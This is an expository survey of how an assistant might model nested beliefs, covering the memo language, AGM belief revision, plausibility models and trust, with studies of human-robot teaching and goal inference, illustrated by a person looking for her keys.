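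Most problems have no such formula. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) models a chaser looking for a runner on a map of Bremen. The chaser imagines a runner who wants to stay out of sight, and this runner imagines a chaser who heads for a random destination. At each step, the program samples K paths for the chaser and L runner paths for each chaser path, so K = 50 and L = 20 would give 1,000 runner paths. The program favours chaser paths from which the runner would be visible for longer.

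Sampling inside sampling can also produce inconsistent estimates, which need not approach the right answer however long the program runs. Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, found this problem in how existing systems handled nested inferences, and set out the conditions under which the estimates do approach the right answer. Zhang and Amin, in *Reasoning about "Reasoning about Reasoning"*, formally defined what programs with nested inferences and recursion mean.

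### A language for theory of mind

*A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents memo, a language designed for models of nested, probabilistic beliefs. Its statements include `thinks`, `chooses`, `observes`, `knows` and `wants`.

Suppose Ana knows that the assistant has put her keys away but doesn't know where. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Zoe tries to guess which bar Ali has gone to. The program below follows the style of that example.

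```
assistant: thinks[
  ana: thinks[
    assistant: chooses(k in Places, wpp=habit(k))
  ],
  ana: chooses(p in Places,
               wpp=exp(E[5 if p == assistant.k else 0]))
]
return E[ assistant[ Pr[ ana.p == {Drawer} ] ] ]
```

The abbreviation `wpp` stands for "with probability proportional to". The inner `thinks` block contains Ana's view of where the assistant puts things. She then chooses a place p to look, and finding the keys there is worth 5 units to her. Because she is uncertain, the program uses `E` to average over the places the keys might be. The last line computes the probability the assistant assigns to her going to the drawer. If Ana thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the assistant chose the drawer and 0.3 that it chose the bowl, the result is about 0.88.

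A programmer could easily forget the `E`. Ana would then choose where to look using the keys' actual location, which she doesn't know. Chandra and colleagues call this clairvoyance, and memo rejects such a program. WebPPL allows the corresponding mistake because it doesn't record which person each random choice belongs to. A condition that favours runs in which Ana finds her keys can then change where the keys are as well as where she looks. With the numbers above, the faulty program gives her a 99% chance of finding them at the first attempt, instead of the 65% implied by her own credences.

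A single Bayesian network can't express this model. Such a network is a fixed diagram of variables, with arrows showing which ones directly affect which others. It could have one variable each for Ana's belief, goal and action, but in the program, her choice depends on an inference she makes using her own model of the assistant. Somebody could calculate the result of that inference separately and enter it into the network as a table, but the network would not contain her reasoning. Because the diagram is fixed, adding Ben or another order of belief would also require a new one. In memo, the programmer adds another statement or `thinks` block.

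A programmer can also write an interactive POMDP in memo, or a simpler model when that is enough. Facts about the home, such as the distance from the door to the drawer, go into ordinary Python functions that the memo program uses. PyPI's *memo* page, written by the project's developers, reports programs that shrank by a factor of three or more and speedups that reached 3,000 times. These are examples, not averages. Faster hardware does not stop the computation from growing exponentially with each level of nesting.

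Several laboratories use memo to model how people reason about one another. A household assistant would also need a person or another program to write a suitable model for each new situation. For Ana's keys, a list of a few types and two levels would probably be enough to predict when she will ask, when she will search and how she will interpret silence. But the list must give unexpected actions some probability. If Ana does something that every type rules out, all the products in Bayes' rule are zero, and the assistant can't use the rule to update its beliefs.

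## How should beliefs be revised when new information contradicts them?

An assistant that helps Ana has to revise its own beliefs and predict how she will revise hers. It may discover that it was wrong about her, for example when she walks straight to the bowl although it thought she had missed the move. It then needs a sound method for deciding what else to stop believing. To predict what Ana will believe after she discovers that she was wrong, the assistant needs an accurate description of how she changes her mind, even if her method is poor.

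### The AGM theory

The standard theory of belief change dates from 1985. Its name, AGM, comes from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, survey the theory and the programs that came before and after it. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains everything that follows logically from any of its members. It defines three operations:

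- **Expansion**, K + α, adds the statement α and all its consequences, even if the result contains a contradiction.
- **Contraction**, K − α, removes enough beliefs that α no longer follows from the rest.
- **Revision**, K * α, adds α and removes enough other beliefs to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity builds revision from the other two operations. The agent first gives up the belief that α is false, then adds α:

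K * α = (K − not α) + α.

Logic alone does not determine which beliefs to give up. Suppose the assistant believes that Ben put the keys in the drawer and that nobody has touched them since. It opens the drawer and finds no keys. The assistant must give up at least one of the two beliefs, but giving up either would restore consistency.

AGM therefore lists conditions, called postulates, that any reasonable revision should meet. The six basic ones are:

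- **Closure:** the result contains all its own logical consequences.
- **Success:** the result contains the new information.
- **Inclusion:** the result contains nothing that simple expansion would not have added.
- **Vacuity:** if the new information doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all.
- **Consistency:** the result is consistent unless the new information contradicts itself.
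- **Extensionality:** logically equivalent pieces of information lead to the same result.

Under two further postulates, learning "α and β" should give the same result as revising by α and then adding β, as long as β is compatible with what the agent believes after the first step.

In 1988 Adam Grove showed that revising beliefs according to these postulates is equivalent to using a ranking of possible worlds by plausibility. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. When it learns α, it believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where α is true. Suppose Ana thinks her keys are most likely in the drawer, next most likely in her coat and least likely in the bowl. When she finds no keys in the drawer, she will believe they are in her coat. The ranking supplies this second guess, which the assistant's plain store of her beliefs lacked. But AGM includes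 no method for finding out a person's ranking, and Almeida and Casals describe current methods as largely ad hoc.

### Belief sets and belief bases

A belief set is infinite because it includes every logical consequence of its members. If Ana believes that her keys are in the drawer, her belief set also contains "the keys are in the drawer or it is raining" and endless similar statements. Programs instead store a finite belief base and derive consequences as needed. This choice can change what the agent believes after a revision.

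The recovery postulate for AGM contraction requires that an agent who gives up a belief and then accepts it again regain all its original beliefs. Suppose Ana finds a note saying that her keys are in the blue bowl. She then notices that the note is a month old, and gives up even the belief that they are in a bowl. Later, Ben tells her that they are in a bowl. Under recovery, she would again believe that they are in the blue one, although Ben never mentioned a colour, because her belief set still contains a consequence of the original belief, "if the keys are in a bowl, it is the blue one". A belief base would have lost its single entry about the blue bowl and gained only "the keys are in a bowl", which is more sensible. Almeida and Casals report many counterexamples to recovery and no widely accepted weaker postulate to replace it.

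A common method for belief bases is kernel contraction. To remove a statement, a program finds every smallest group of entries that implies it and deletes at least one entry from each group. The assistant might have two such groups of reasons for believing that the keys are in the drawer:

- Ben put them there, and nobody has touched them since.
- Ana said they were there, and she is usually right about her keys.

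The assistant could keep both reports and delete "nobody has touched them since" and "she is usually right about her keys". It needs a ranking of the entries to decide which ones to delete. Contracting a base before each addition would also prevent the contradictions that can build up in Lorini and Romero's belief bases, where actions only add entries.

### The keys were never there, or somebody moved them

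AGM describes how to learn more about a world that stays the same. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that the AGM postulates need drastic changes when the world has changed. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2018) summarise the difference between revision and update in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change*. Revision selects, from all the worlds that fit the new information, those closest to the old beliefs as a whole. Update, which is used when the world has changed, takes each world the agent considered possible and finds the world closest to it in which the new information is true.

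Suppose Ben put Ana's keys and charger away together, but the assistant doesn't know whether he put both in the drawer or both in the bowl. It then learns one of three things:

| New information | If both were in the drawer | If both were in the bowl | Where is the charger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys were never in the drawer | impossible | nothing changes | in the bowl |
| Ben has just made sure that the keys are in the bowl | the keys go to the bowl, the charger stays | nothing changes | in either place |
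| Ben has just moved the keys from the drawer to the bowl | the keys go to the bowl, the charger stays | impossible | in the drawer |

The first row is a revision and the second is an update. The third combines them, because the message also reveals where the keys used to be. All three messages imply that the keys are now in the bowl, but each leads to a different conclusion about the charger. Aravanis (2021) describes a similar puzzle about a book and a magazine, which Katsuno and Mendelzon used to show that AGM revision gives unreasonable results when the world changes.

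Planning programs usually apply update to the effects of actions, and revision to what the agent senses or hears. The division is less clear when an observation is surprising. If the assistant expects to find keys in a drawer and the drawer is empty, it may have been wrong all along, or somebody may have just taken them. An agent that only updates would always conclude that somebody took them. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part ii* (1994) argues that Katsuno and Mendelzon's form of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

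Nested beliefs can require both revision and update. When Ana learns that she was wrong about where her keys were, she revises her beliefs, since the keys have not moved in the meantime. The assistant must update its beliefs about Ana, because her mind is part of the world it tracks and has just changed. To do this, it has to predict how she will revise her beliefs. If the assistant instead finds out that Ana was watching through the doorway when the keys were moved, her beliefs have not changed since then, and the assistant must revise its beliefs about her.

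### Changing one's mind more than once

The AGM postulates cover a single revision. They determine what Ana believes after she finds the drawer empty, but not how she then ranks the remaining places. If the assistant stores only her new belief, "the keys are in my coat", it cannot predict what she will think if the keys aren't there either. It has to store her whole ranking and update it each time she learns something.

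There are several ways to revise beliefs. Suppose Ana thinks the keys are most likely in the drawer, then her coat, the bowl and the car. She learns that they are not in the drawer, and later that they are not in her coat.

| Policy | Ranking after the first discovery | Belief after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: move only the best world that fits to the top | coat, drawer, bowl, car | the drawer |
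| Moderate: put all worlds that fit above all those that don't | coat, bowl, car, drawer | the bowl |
| Radical: delete all worlds that don't fit | coat, bowl, car | the bowl |

In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed additional postulates for repeated revision. Learning α should not change the order among the worlds where α is true, or among those where α is false. It should also never make a world where α is true less plausible relative to one where α is false. The conservative and moderate policies both satisfy these postulates, although they send Ana to different places.

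The right policy for predicting her depends on how she learned that the drawer was empty. If Ben mentioned it in passing, she may well go back and check, as the conservative policy predicts. If she emptied the drawer herself, the moderate policy fits better. The radical policy would be a mistake if the keys had slipped behind the drawer's lining, because under that policy nothing could lead her to believe they were there.

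### When no possible world is left

Standard dynamic epistemic logic handles nested beliefs but does not rank possible worlds by plausibility. If Ana believes her keys are elsewhere and the assistant tells her they are in the bowl, the product update deletes the only world she considered possible, and she counts as believing everything. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) shows the same failure with Alice, who believes she locked her office door and then hears from Bob that it was open.

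Plausibility models fix this by ranking worlds by how plausible each agent finds them. An agent believes what is true in the worlds it finds most plausible, but less plausible worlds stay in the model. Ana can then believe that her keys are in the drawer without having ruled out the bowl. The ranking also determines her conditional beliefs. She believes φ given ψ if φ is true in the most plausible of the worlds where ψ is true. The assistant can therefore predict what she will believe if she finds the drawer empty.

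Event models can also rank events by plausibility. Suppose the assistant says "the keys are in the bowl", and Ana thinks it could be either right or mistaken. The update pairs the event in which the assistant is right with the bowl world, and the event in which it is mistaken with the drawer world. It then ranks the pairs by the plausibility of their events, using the old ranking of the worlds only to break ties. Ana comes to believe that the keys are in the bowl if she finds it more plausible that the assistant is right, and goes on believing that they are in the drawer if she finds a mistake more plausible. The update keeps both worlds, so she can change her mind again later. As *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) explains, logicians developed systems of this kind for nested beliefs and repeated revision.

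The assistant can revise its own beliefs about Ana in the same way. It might rank the world where she missed the move above the one where she watched from the doorway. If she then walks straight to the bowl, the assistant switches to the second world and concludes that she knows about the move.

Belardinelli and Zhang point out two limits of plausibility models. An agent in such a model is always right about its own beliefs, so the model can't represent an employer who claims to believe in gender equality but in fact believes that one gender is better qualified, and hires accordingly. Plausibility models also can't capture a hedged announcement, such as "your keys might not be in the drawer", that makes somebody suspend judgement without adopting any new factual belief. An assistant that is unsure may want to make such announcements. Belardinelli and Zhang propose an operation on ordinary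 Kripke models instead. If the listener believes a statement, the operation adds worlds where the statement is false to those she considers possible; otherwise, it changes nothing. The operation violates many of the AGM postulates, partly because changing someone's beliefs can also change whether sentences about those beliefs are true.

Re-ranking worlds only helps if the model contains the right one. In *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery*, Cignarale and Kuznets (2023) describe a puzzle in which two players each receive a natural number and know that the numbers are consecutive. Player a has 1 and player b has 2. Player a was taught that the natural numbers start at 1, so he says at once that he knows b's number. Player b counts 0 as a natural number, so she expects him to be unsure of her number. No world in her model fits what he said, and her beliefs become inconsistent.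 A person would ask what player a might be assuming, realise that he starts counting at 1, and work out his number too. Cignarale and Kuznets formalise this as a private change to an agent's background assumptions. Several changes are usually possible, and the paper offers only rules of thumb for choosing one. The assistant would need to make a similar change if Ana went to a cupboard that it had never considered, perhaps because she keeps spare keys there.

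### A robot that plans with conditional beliefs

*Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) presents EPike, a planner built on plausibility models. In the paper's example, a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a person gets coffee or orange juice. The coffee has to go in the mug and the juice in the glass, but the person thinks any combination will do. Each world in the robot's model is a list of the task's rules, and the person finds the world without the rule about matching drinks to containers more plausible.

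The robot can wait until the person has chosen a drink and then bring the right container. It can also explain the rule, announce what it intends to do or ask a question. It chooses by simulating how the team's next three physical actions might go, predicting the person's choices from the person's own beliefs. An explanation or a question lowers a plan's score by 10%, and announcing an intention lowers it by 15%. An action that would surprise the person scores zero, so the robot explains such an action before taking it. In the model, an explanation is an announcement of what the robot believes, and the person's conditional beliefs determine whether they accept it.

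Zhang and Williams tested EPike on making breakfast, word puzzles, search and rescue, and randomly generated tasks. They compared it with a version that assumes its partner shares all its beliefs. With enough time to plan, EPike succeeded more often on the random tasks, and its failure rate was always lower. When it did not succeed, it had usually run out of time to find a good action rather than taken a wrong one. Planning took much longer when the partners disagreed about more rules.

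Each team consisted of two copies of the same program, so the tests did not measure how well EPike predicts people. EPike also received its partner's initial beliefs as input, including how the partner would revise them. An assistant in Ana's home would have to learn these. All actions in EPike are public, so it couldn't handle the unseen move that gave Ana her false belief.

### Revising beliefs about other people's beliefs

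AGM was designed for a single agent, but Huang and colleagues mention several extensions to nested beliefs. Guillaume Aucher generalised the AGM postulates to several agents in 2010. In 2016, Tim Miller and Christian Muise studied how to update sets of nested belief literals, the restricted sentences that the planner RP-MEP uses.

Huang and colleagues' own planner, MEPK, accepts any sentence about nested beliefs, including those with "or". It represents what Ana believes as a list of possibilities. She believes that one of them is true and considers each of them possible. The two kinds of change then work as follows:

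- **Revision.** If some of her possibilities fit the new information, MEPK keeps only those. If none fits, it changes each one as little as possible.
- **Update.** MEPK changes every possibility separately, whether or not some of them already fit.

If Ana thinks her keys are in the drawer or her coat and then sees that the drawer is empty, revision leaves only the coat. If she watches Ben put them in the bowl, update changes both possibilities to the bowl. A possibility can also describe what someone else believes, so MEPK applies the same rules to that nested belief, and so on until it reaches plain facts. It uses revision for sensing, and update for physical actions and messages. Treating messages as updates makes sense because MEPK plans from a third person's point of view, in which Ana's beliefs are part of the world and telling her something changes them.

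MEPK's plans branch according to what the agents find, such as "look in room 1, and if the box is not there, look in room 2". In one task, two agents had to find four boxes in four rooms and tell each other about them. MEPK took 77 seconds, and an earlier planner took 35 minutes. In a communication task with seven agents, however, MEPK took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for a planner by Muise and colleagues that converts beliefs into ordinary planning variables. Deep nesting alone did not make planning slow in a small problem. A two-agent task with beliefs nested seven deep took 0.14 seconds. A large number of sensing actions slowed planning far more. In a card game, planning took 0.02 seconds with 48 possible questions and 28 seconds with a hundred.

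MEPK can represent only simple factual common knowledge, so it approximates other common knowledge with a few levels of nesting. It also doesn't rank possibilities by plausibility. If Ana is certain that her keys are in the drawer and then finds the drawer empty, all the other places are equally close to her earlier belief by MEPK's measure. MEPK therefore predicts that she will think the keys are somewhere else, but not where she will look first.

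### Credences, uncertain evidence and surprises

For an assistant that uses credences, the counterpart of revision is conditioning, which changes credences by Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule requires the assistant to be certain of its evidence. But a blurred camera image might only make it 60% sure that Ana looked back as she left the room. Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, covers such cases. If the evidence e now has credence q, the new credence in a hypothesis h is

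P′(h) = q × P(h | e) + (1 − q) × P(h | not e).

Suppose the probability that Ana knows about the bowl is 0.9 if she looked back and 0.1 if she did not. Before the assistant saw the image, it thought there was a 0.2 probability that she had looked back, so its credence that she knew was 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The image raised the probability that she had looked back, q, to 0.6, so the assistant's credence that she knew rose to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If q is 1, the rule is the same as ordinary conditioning.

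The rule assumes that the image changes only the credence in e, not what e implies about h. Here q is the assistant's final credence in e, which already takes its earlier credence into account. If the assistant views the same image twice, q should stay at 0.6. A program that counted each viewing as new evidence would grow more confident without reason. With several uncertain pieces of evidence, the result can depend on the order in which they arrive, which never happens with ordinary conditioning.

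Neither rule helps if the true hypothesis started with a probability of zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero, however strong the evidence is. If the assistant assigned zero probability to Ana having watched from the doorway, seeing her walk to the bowl can't raise that probability.

The simplest precaution is to give every hypothesis some probability and to include one that stands for "something else". The assistant can then still update its probabilities, but "something else" doesn't predict what Ana will do next, so the assistant still has to find a better explanation. Another approach uses ranking functions, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 1988. They give each world a whole number for how surprising it would be, with 0 for the least surprising. Suppose Ana gives the drawer 0, her coat 1 and the bowl 3. When she rules out the drawer, she subtracts 1 from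 the others, so her coat has 0 and the bowl has 2. Each step up in rank is like a drop of an order of magnitude in probability, so a ranking function combines an AGM ranking with something close to conditioning.

Almeida and Casals suggest a third link between the two approaches. A program could reason with probabilities and believe every statement with a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. But these beliefs can contradict one another. If the keys are equally likely to be in any of twenty places, the program would believe of each place that the keys are not there, and also that they are in one of the twenty. Almeida and Casals include a final consistency check, which would fail in a case like this.

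### Whether Ana believes the assistant

Under AGM's success postulate, an agent always accepts new information. Ana might not accept it, especially if she remembers putting her keys in the drawer. Researchers have developed forms of revision that let an agent reject a report or accept only part of it.

Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, models trust as a judgement about which situations a source can tell apart. In his example, a doctor tells a patient that she has a throat infection and that the diamond in her necklace is fake. The patient trusts the doctor to tell sick people from healthy ones, but not real diamonds from fakes. She handles the report in two steps:

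1. She widens it to include every situation that she doesn't trust the doctor to distinguish from the one the doctor described. Only "you are ill" is left.
2. She revises her beliefs by this widened report in the usual AGM way. She now believes that she is ill and that her diamond is real.

This can explain why a report fails to help. The assistant says, "Your keys are in the bowl." Ana trusts it to recognise keys, but not to tell hers from Ben's, so the widened report is "somebody's keys are in the bowl". She still finds it most plausible that her own are in the drawer, so she concludes that the keys in the bowl are Ben's and continues to the drawer. If the assistant can foresee this, it can mention the red tag on her key ring or bring her the keys.

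When two trusted sources contradict each other, no situation fits both reports. Hunter therefore adds a measure of how strongly an agent trusts a source to tell any two situations apart, so that the agent believes the report it trusts most. His model deals mainly with expertise rather than honesty, and it takes the level of trust as given. An assistant would also have to learn how much Ana trusts it, and her trust may fall each time it is wrong.

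Trust also affects the result when beliefs are probabilities. Suppose Ana assigns a probability of 0.95 to the drawer and 0.05 to the bowl. If she thinks the assistant is right 90% of the time, hearing it say "the bowl" raises her probability for the bowl to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32, so she will still go to the drawer. If she thinks it is right 99% of the time, her probability for the bowl rises to about 0.84.

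### How people change their minds

AGM and related theories describe how ideal reasoners revise their beliefs. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) ran three online experiments, with 62, 60 and 60 participants, to study how people revise theirs (*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*). In a typical problem, participants were told a general rule, such as that worried people find it hard to concentrate, and that a certain person was worried. They then learned that this person had concentrated without difficulty.

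In the first experiment, participants explained the conflict in their own words. Of the explanations the researchers could classify, 83% changed or rejected the rule and the rest rejected the fact. For example, people said that some worried people have good ways of coping. In the second experiment, participants received explanations of this kind, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and said how they would change their beliefs. Of the classified answers, 86% changed the rule or made broader changes.

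Vasileiou and colleagues call these changes "non-minimal" because a rule carries more information than a single fact. As they acknowledge, classical revision of belief bases treats dropping the rule and dropping the fact as equally acceptable. The third experiment is therefore better evidence that people change more than they need to. It replaced each general rule with several specific statements, so the researchers could count the changes. In 67% of the classified answers, people changed more statements than consistency required. They averaged 2.1 changes in the simplest problems, where one was enough, and 3.8 in the hardest, where two were enough. The explanations may have encouraged this, since they all gave a reason to doubt the rule.

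Ana remembers leaving her keys in the drawer, and she believes that the assistant never moves her things. When she finds the drawer empty, the pattern suggests that she is more likely to doubt the general belief than her memory. She may then also wonder whether her charger and wallet are still where she left them. A theory in which people give up as few beliefs as possible would not predict these new doubts. The assistant could prevent them by saying, "I moved your keys to the bowl, but I haven't touched anything else."

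*Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) proposes a framework in which an AI system uses explanations in this way to revise its model of a person. Vasileiou and colleagues still leave building such a method into AI systems to future work.

### What exists as software

Almeida and Casals found that working programs based on the theory are "still relatively rare". The Tweety software library implements AGM-style contraction and revision for belief bases. Other tools find and repair contradictions in ontologies, which are large structured vocabularies used in fields such as medicine. Some use kernel contraction and run as plug-ins for an ontology editor, where a human expert can help choose what to delete.

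Exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, so practical programs rely on approximations. Almeida and Casals suggest that developers could reuse truth maintenance systems, which date from the 1970s and record the reasons for each belief. When a reason turns out to be false, such a system can find every belief that depended on it without checking all the others. A household assistant could also use these records to tell Ana why it had thought her keys were in the drawer. Nobody has systematically compared these systems with modern revision programs, so it is not known which would run faster.

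## How deep must the nesting go, and when does it change what helps?

Each extra order of belief multiplies the computation, so an assistant should track what Ana believes about the assistant only if her belief could change what it should do. Often her belief would make no difference. For example, if the assistant knows that her keys are in the bowl and sees her heading for the drawer to get them, it should tell her where they are, whether or not she thinks it knows.

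Ana's beliefs about the assistant start to matter when it doesn't know where the keys are. Suppose it thinks they are equally likely to be in the drawer or the bowl, while Ana is 70% sure they are in the drawer. Phoning Ben, who knows where they are, would take her one unit of effort, and going to the wrong place first would waste five. At 70%, she would phone. But if she expects the assistant to speak up when she is wrong, its silence makes her about 96% sure, and she goes straight to the drawer. By the assistant's estimate, this wastes 2.5 units on average, more than the one unit that phoning Ben would take.

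Saying "I don't know where they are" therefore saves her 1.5 units if she is relying on the assistant, and nothing if she isn't. If she loses 0.3 units by hearing the remark, the assistant should make it whenever its credence that she is relying on it exceeds 0.2. This credence is about a second-order belief, because Ana's reliance depends on whether she thinks the assistant knows.

### Teaching an assistant that seems to have understood

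To teach well, a person has to judge what the learner has already understood. If Ana shows the assistant that her keys and charger belong in the drawer, she may think she has taught it a rule about things she takes to work. The assistant may still think the rule could be about small objects. As long as she believes it has understood, she has no reason to show it a small object that belongs elsewhere, such as a pencil.

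Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, studied this problem with a card-sorting task. Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, each with three possible values. A rule picks one of these features and assigns one of its values to each of two bins. For example, red cards go in bin 1, blue cards go in bin 2, and green cards can go in either. There are 24 possible rules. The person knows the rule and places one card at a time, and after each card the learner says something about what it believes. The person tries to end the session when they think the learner knows the rule, and has to carry on if it doesn't.

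Two habits can make people teach this badly. People using the representativeness heuristic judge how likely something is by how typical it looks, so a teacher keeps placing red and blue cards and neglects the cards that would rule out shape or number. People with confirmation bias look for what they already expect, so the teacher waits for remarks about red and blue rather than about diamonds, for example.

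The second-order learner takes these habits into account as follows:

1. It keeps credences over the rules and over several models of the teacher, which differ in how strongly the habits affect them. Each model includes what that teacher would think the learner believes.
2. After each card, it gives more weight to the models that predicted the card.
3. It compares its own credences with the ones the teacher probably attributes to it.
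4. If the gap is small, it makes one statement about its confidence, such as "I think the Class is Shape". If the gap is large, it first mentions what the teacher seems to want it to know, then names an alternative that it has not ruled out.

The learner uses an interactive POMDP to track these beliefs but not to plan, which avoids the most demanding part of the computation. Callaghan and colleagues did not test a first-order learner. The teacher always knows the rule, so modeling the teacher's belief about the rule would add nothing.

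They recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, excluding three who misunderstood the task and two whose program malfunctioned. Everyone taught three learners, in varying order, and could earn up to a dollar for stopping as soon as the learner knew the rule. One was the second-order learner, and the other two had no model of the teacher. To make the comparison fair, these two could also make two statements at once, but both statements were about their own confidence. The "same-timing" learner made two statements whenever the second-order model would have detected a gap, and the "random-timing" learner did so at random.

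The researchers measured how informative each card was, compared with the best card the person could have placed at that moment.

| Measure | Second-order against same-timing | Second-order against random-timing |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of the card after one statement | no significant difference reported | higher (p < 0.0006) |
| Informativeness of the card after two statements | higher (p < 0.0025) | higher (p < 0.003) |
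| Cards placed before successfully ending the session | fewer (p < 0.044) | no significant difference |
| Rated usefulness of the feedback | 3.62 against 3.14 | 3.62 against 3.14 |

The result for the number of cards is weak because the overall test across the three learners was not significant (p < 0.082). Callaghan and colleagues also found no significant differences in total time, time per card or the number of cards people placed after the learner already knew the rule. People did not notice that they taught the second-order learner better. They were no more confident that it had understood and found teaching it no more pleasant, and many wrote that they could not tell the learners apart.

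The same-timing learner also drew out more informative cards after one statement than the random-timing learner did (p < 0.025), so choosing when to say more helps by itself. The gain after two statements may come from an accurate estimate of what the teacher believed, or from the wording, from which the teacher can learn that the point they seem to be making is still in doubt. A learner that used this wording at random moments would have separated the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

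Callaghan and colleagues say that the task is too simple to represent real interactions and that they modelled only two of people's many biases. They also say that interactive POMDPs must require less computation before the method can handle more complex tasks.

### Goals that rest on a wrong idea of the assistant

A person who gives an assistant a goal has some idea of how the assistant will carry it out. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) examines what happens when this idea is wrong. In its example, a person asks a robot for a cup of tea and tells it to fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb up, take the good tea leaves and make the tea. The person doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. If the robot considered only the stated goal, it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

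The robot can still learn from a plan that it is unable to follow:

1. It simulates the plan in the person's model of the robot. In the resulting state, there is tea made with good leaves, the ladder is by the cupboard and the robot has used it.
2. It assumes that everything the person wants is part of this state. If it can bring about the whole state in some other way, it does so without asking anything.
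3. Otherwise, it asks about one fact at a time, such as whether using the ladder matters, starting with the facts whose answers would tell it most about whether it can achieve the goal.
4. It stops asking once it can achieve everything the person has confirmed and everything it has not yet asked about, or once the person wants something it can't achieve.

A general question such as "Is tea all you want?" would not work, because it would never occur to the person to specify that tea must contain water.

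To estimate whether a fact f belongs to the goal, the robot checks whether it would explain the effort in the person's plan:

P(f is in the goal) ∝ exp(−β |C − C_f|).

C is the cost of the person's plan, and C_f is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that, in the person's model, achieves both the stated goal and f. The ladder plan has five steps. If the person only wanted tea, they would need just two steps, taking the nearest leaves and making the tea. Adding "the leaves are good" to the goal makes five steps necessary, so C − C_f is 0 and this fact gets a weight of 1. With β at 1, a fact that the two-step plan would already achieve gets a weight of e⁻³, or about 0.05.

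Mechergui and Sreedharan proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, like ordinary planning. They tested their method on 25 standard planning problems, with a simulated person whose model of the robot lacked some of the conditions and effects of its actions. In 13 of these problems, the robot didn't need to ask anything, although there were up to 69 facts it could have asked about. In problems about stacking blocks, it had to ask about most of the facts.

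The method requires the robot to know what the person thinks it can do. The tests supplied this information, but an assistant in Ana's home would have to find it out. Representing it doesn't require deep nesting, though. What the robot can do is a fact about the world, so "Ana thinks I can climb ladders" is only a first-order belief.

The method also assumes that the true goal includes everything in the stated one, which excludes a common kind of misunderstanding. Ana may ask the assistant to open the drawer only because she thinks the assistant can't pick up anything as small as her keys. She wants only the keys, but the method would treat the open drawer as part of her goal.

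### Help that the person has to notice

People also interpret what an assistant does, and help they don't notice may be useless to them. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a rescue commander who needs a medical kit but doesn't know which room it is in. A robot on the same floor is already taking a fire extinguisher to room E. It collects the kit on the way, shows the commander what is in its wagon and leaves the wagon in room E. If the robot hadn't shown her, she would still have searched every room.

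Their planner therefore accepts a plan only if the person, acting on what she will then believe, can reach her goal at a lower cost. Among these plans it minimises

αk + (1 − α)Δ,

where k is the number of steps the robot takes before she starts, Δ is the change in her own cost, which is negative when she saves effort, and α sets how much her waiting counts. The robot may also choose to hide details that would only complicate her decision.

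The planner has to represent only the person's first-order beliefs, because it predicts where she will think the kit is. It needs her goal, what she can see and how she plans as inputs, and it assumes that she is paying attention. Similarly, if the assistant puts Ana's charger in her bag the night before, it should do so where she can see, or she will look for it in the drawer the next morning.

Predicting how a person will react to the assistant's movements can require deeper nesting, because the reaction depends on what the person thinks the assistant is doing. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether a program can infer this belief from the person's movements. Participants moved a character across a grid past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place or chased them. The researchers told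 participants beforehand how the robot would behave and checked that they had understood.

From the moves of 92 people, the program picked the right one of these four models 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It tended to confuse the robot that stood still with the one heading for a fixed place, and the random robot with the chasing one. People can safely pass close to the first pair but not the second, so their moves showed how wary they were more clearly than what they expected the robot to do. Knowing which model a person held did not significantly improve the program's estimate of where they were going, which was already clear from their path.

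### Settling the goal with one signal

A person who expects the assistant to interpret their moves can choose moves that are easy to interpret. Lazarski and Fisac use this to correct the robot that built shape B even for someone who wanted A. The robot had made that mistake because the person's best move, placing a block at the side, also suited B.

Their solution stacks four models:

- a human who acts as if alone and ignores the robot;
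- a robot that interprets moves as coming from that human;
- a human who anticipates how that robot will respond, and picks moves accordingly;
- a robot that interprets moves as coming from the human who anticipates.

Each correctly placed block earns one point and each wrong one loses a point. The human who anticipates expects the robot to be imperfect, so that it usually makes the move it thinks better but sometimes makes the other. Under the softmax rule with the robot's β at 1, the two moves have these expected values for the pair:

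| The human wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| B | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants B now prefers the top, even though the two moves were equally good for building B alone, because a block at the side would leave the robot in doubt and the robot might then spoil the shape. A robot that reasons this far can conclude from a block at the side that the human wants A, and its credence in A approaches 1 as the human's choices become more reliable. The preference for the top depends on the robot in the middle of the stack being imperfect. If that robot always made the better move, someone who wanted B would expect 2 points either way.

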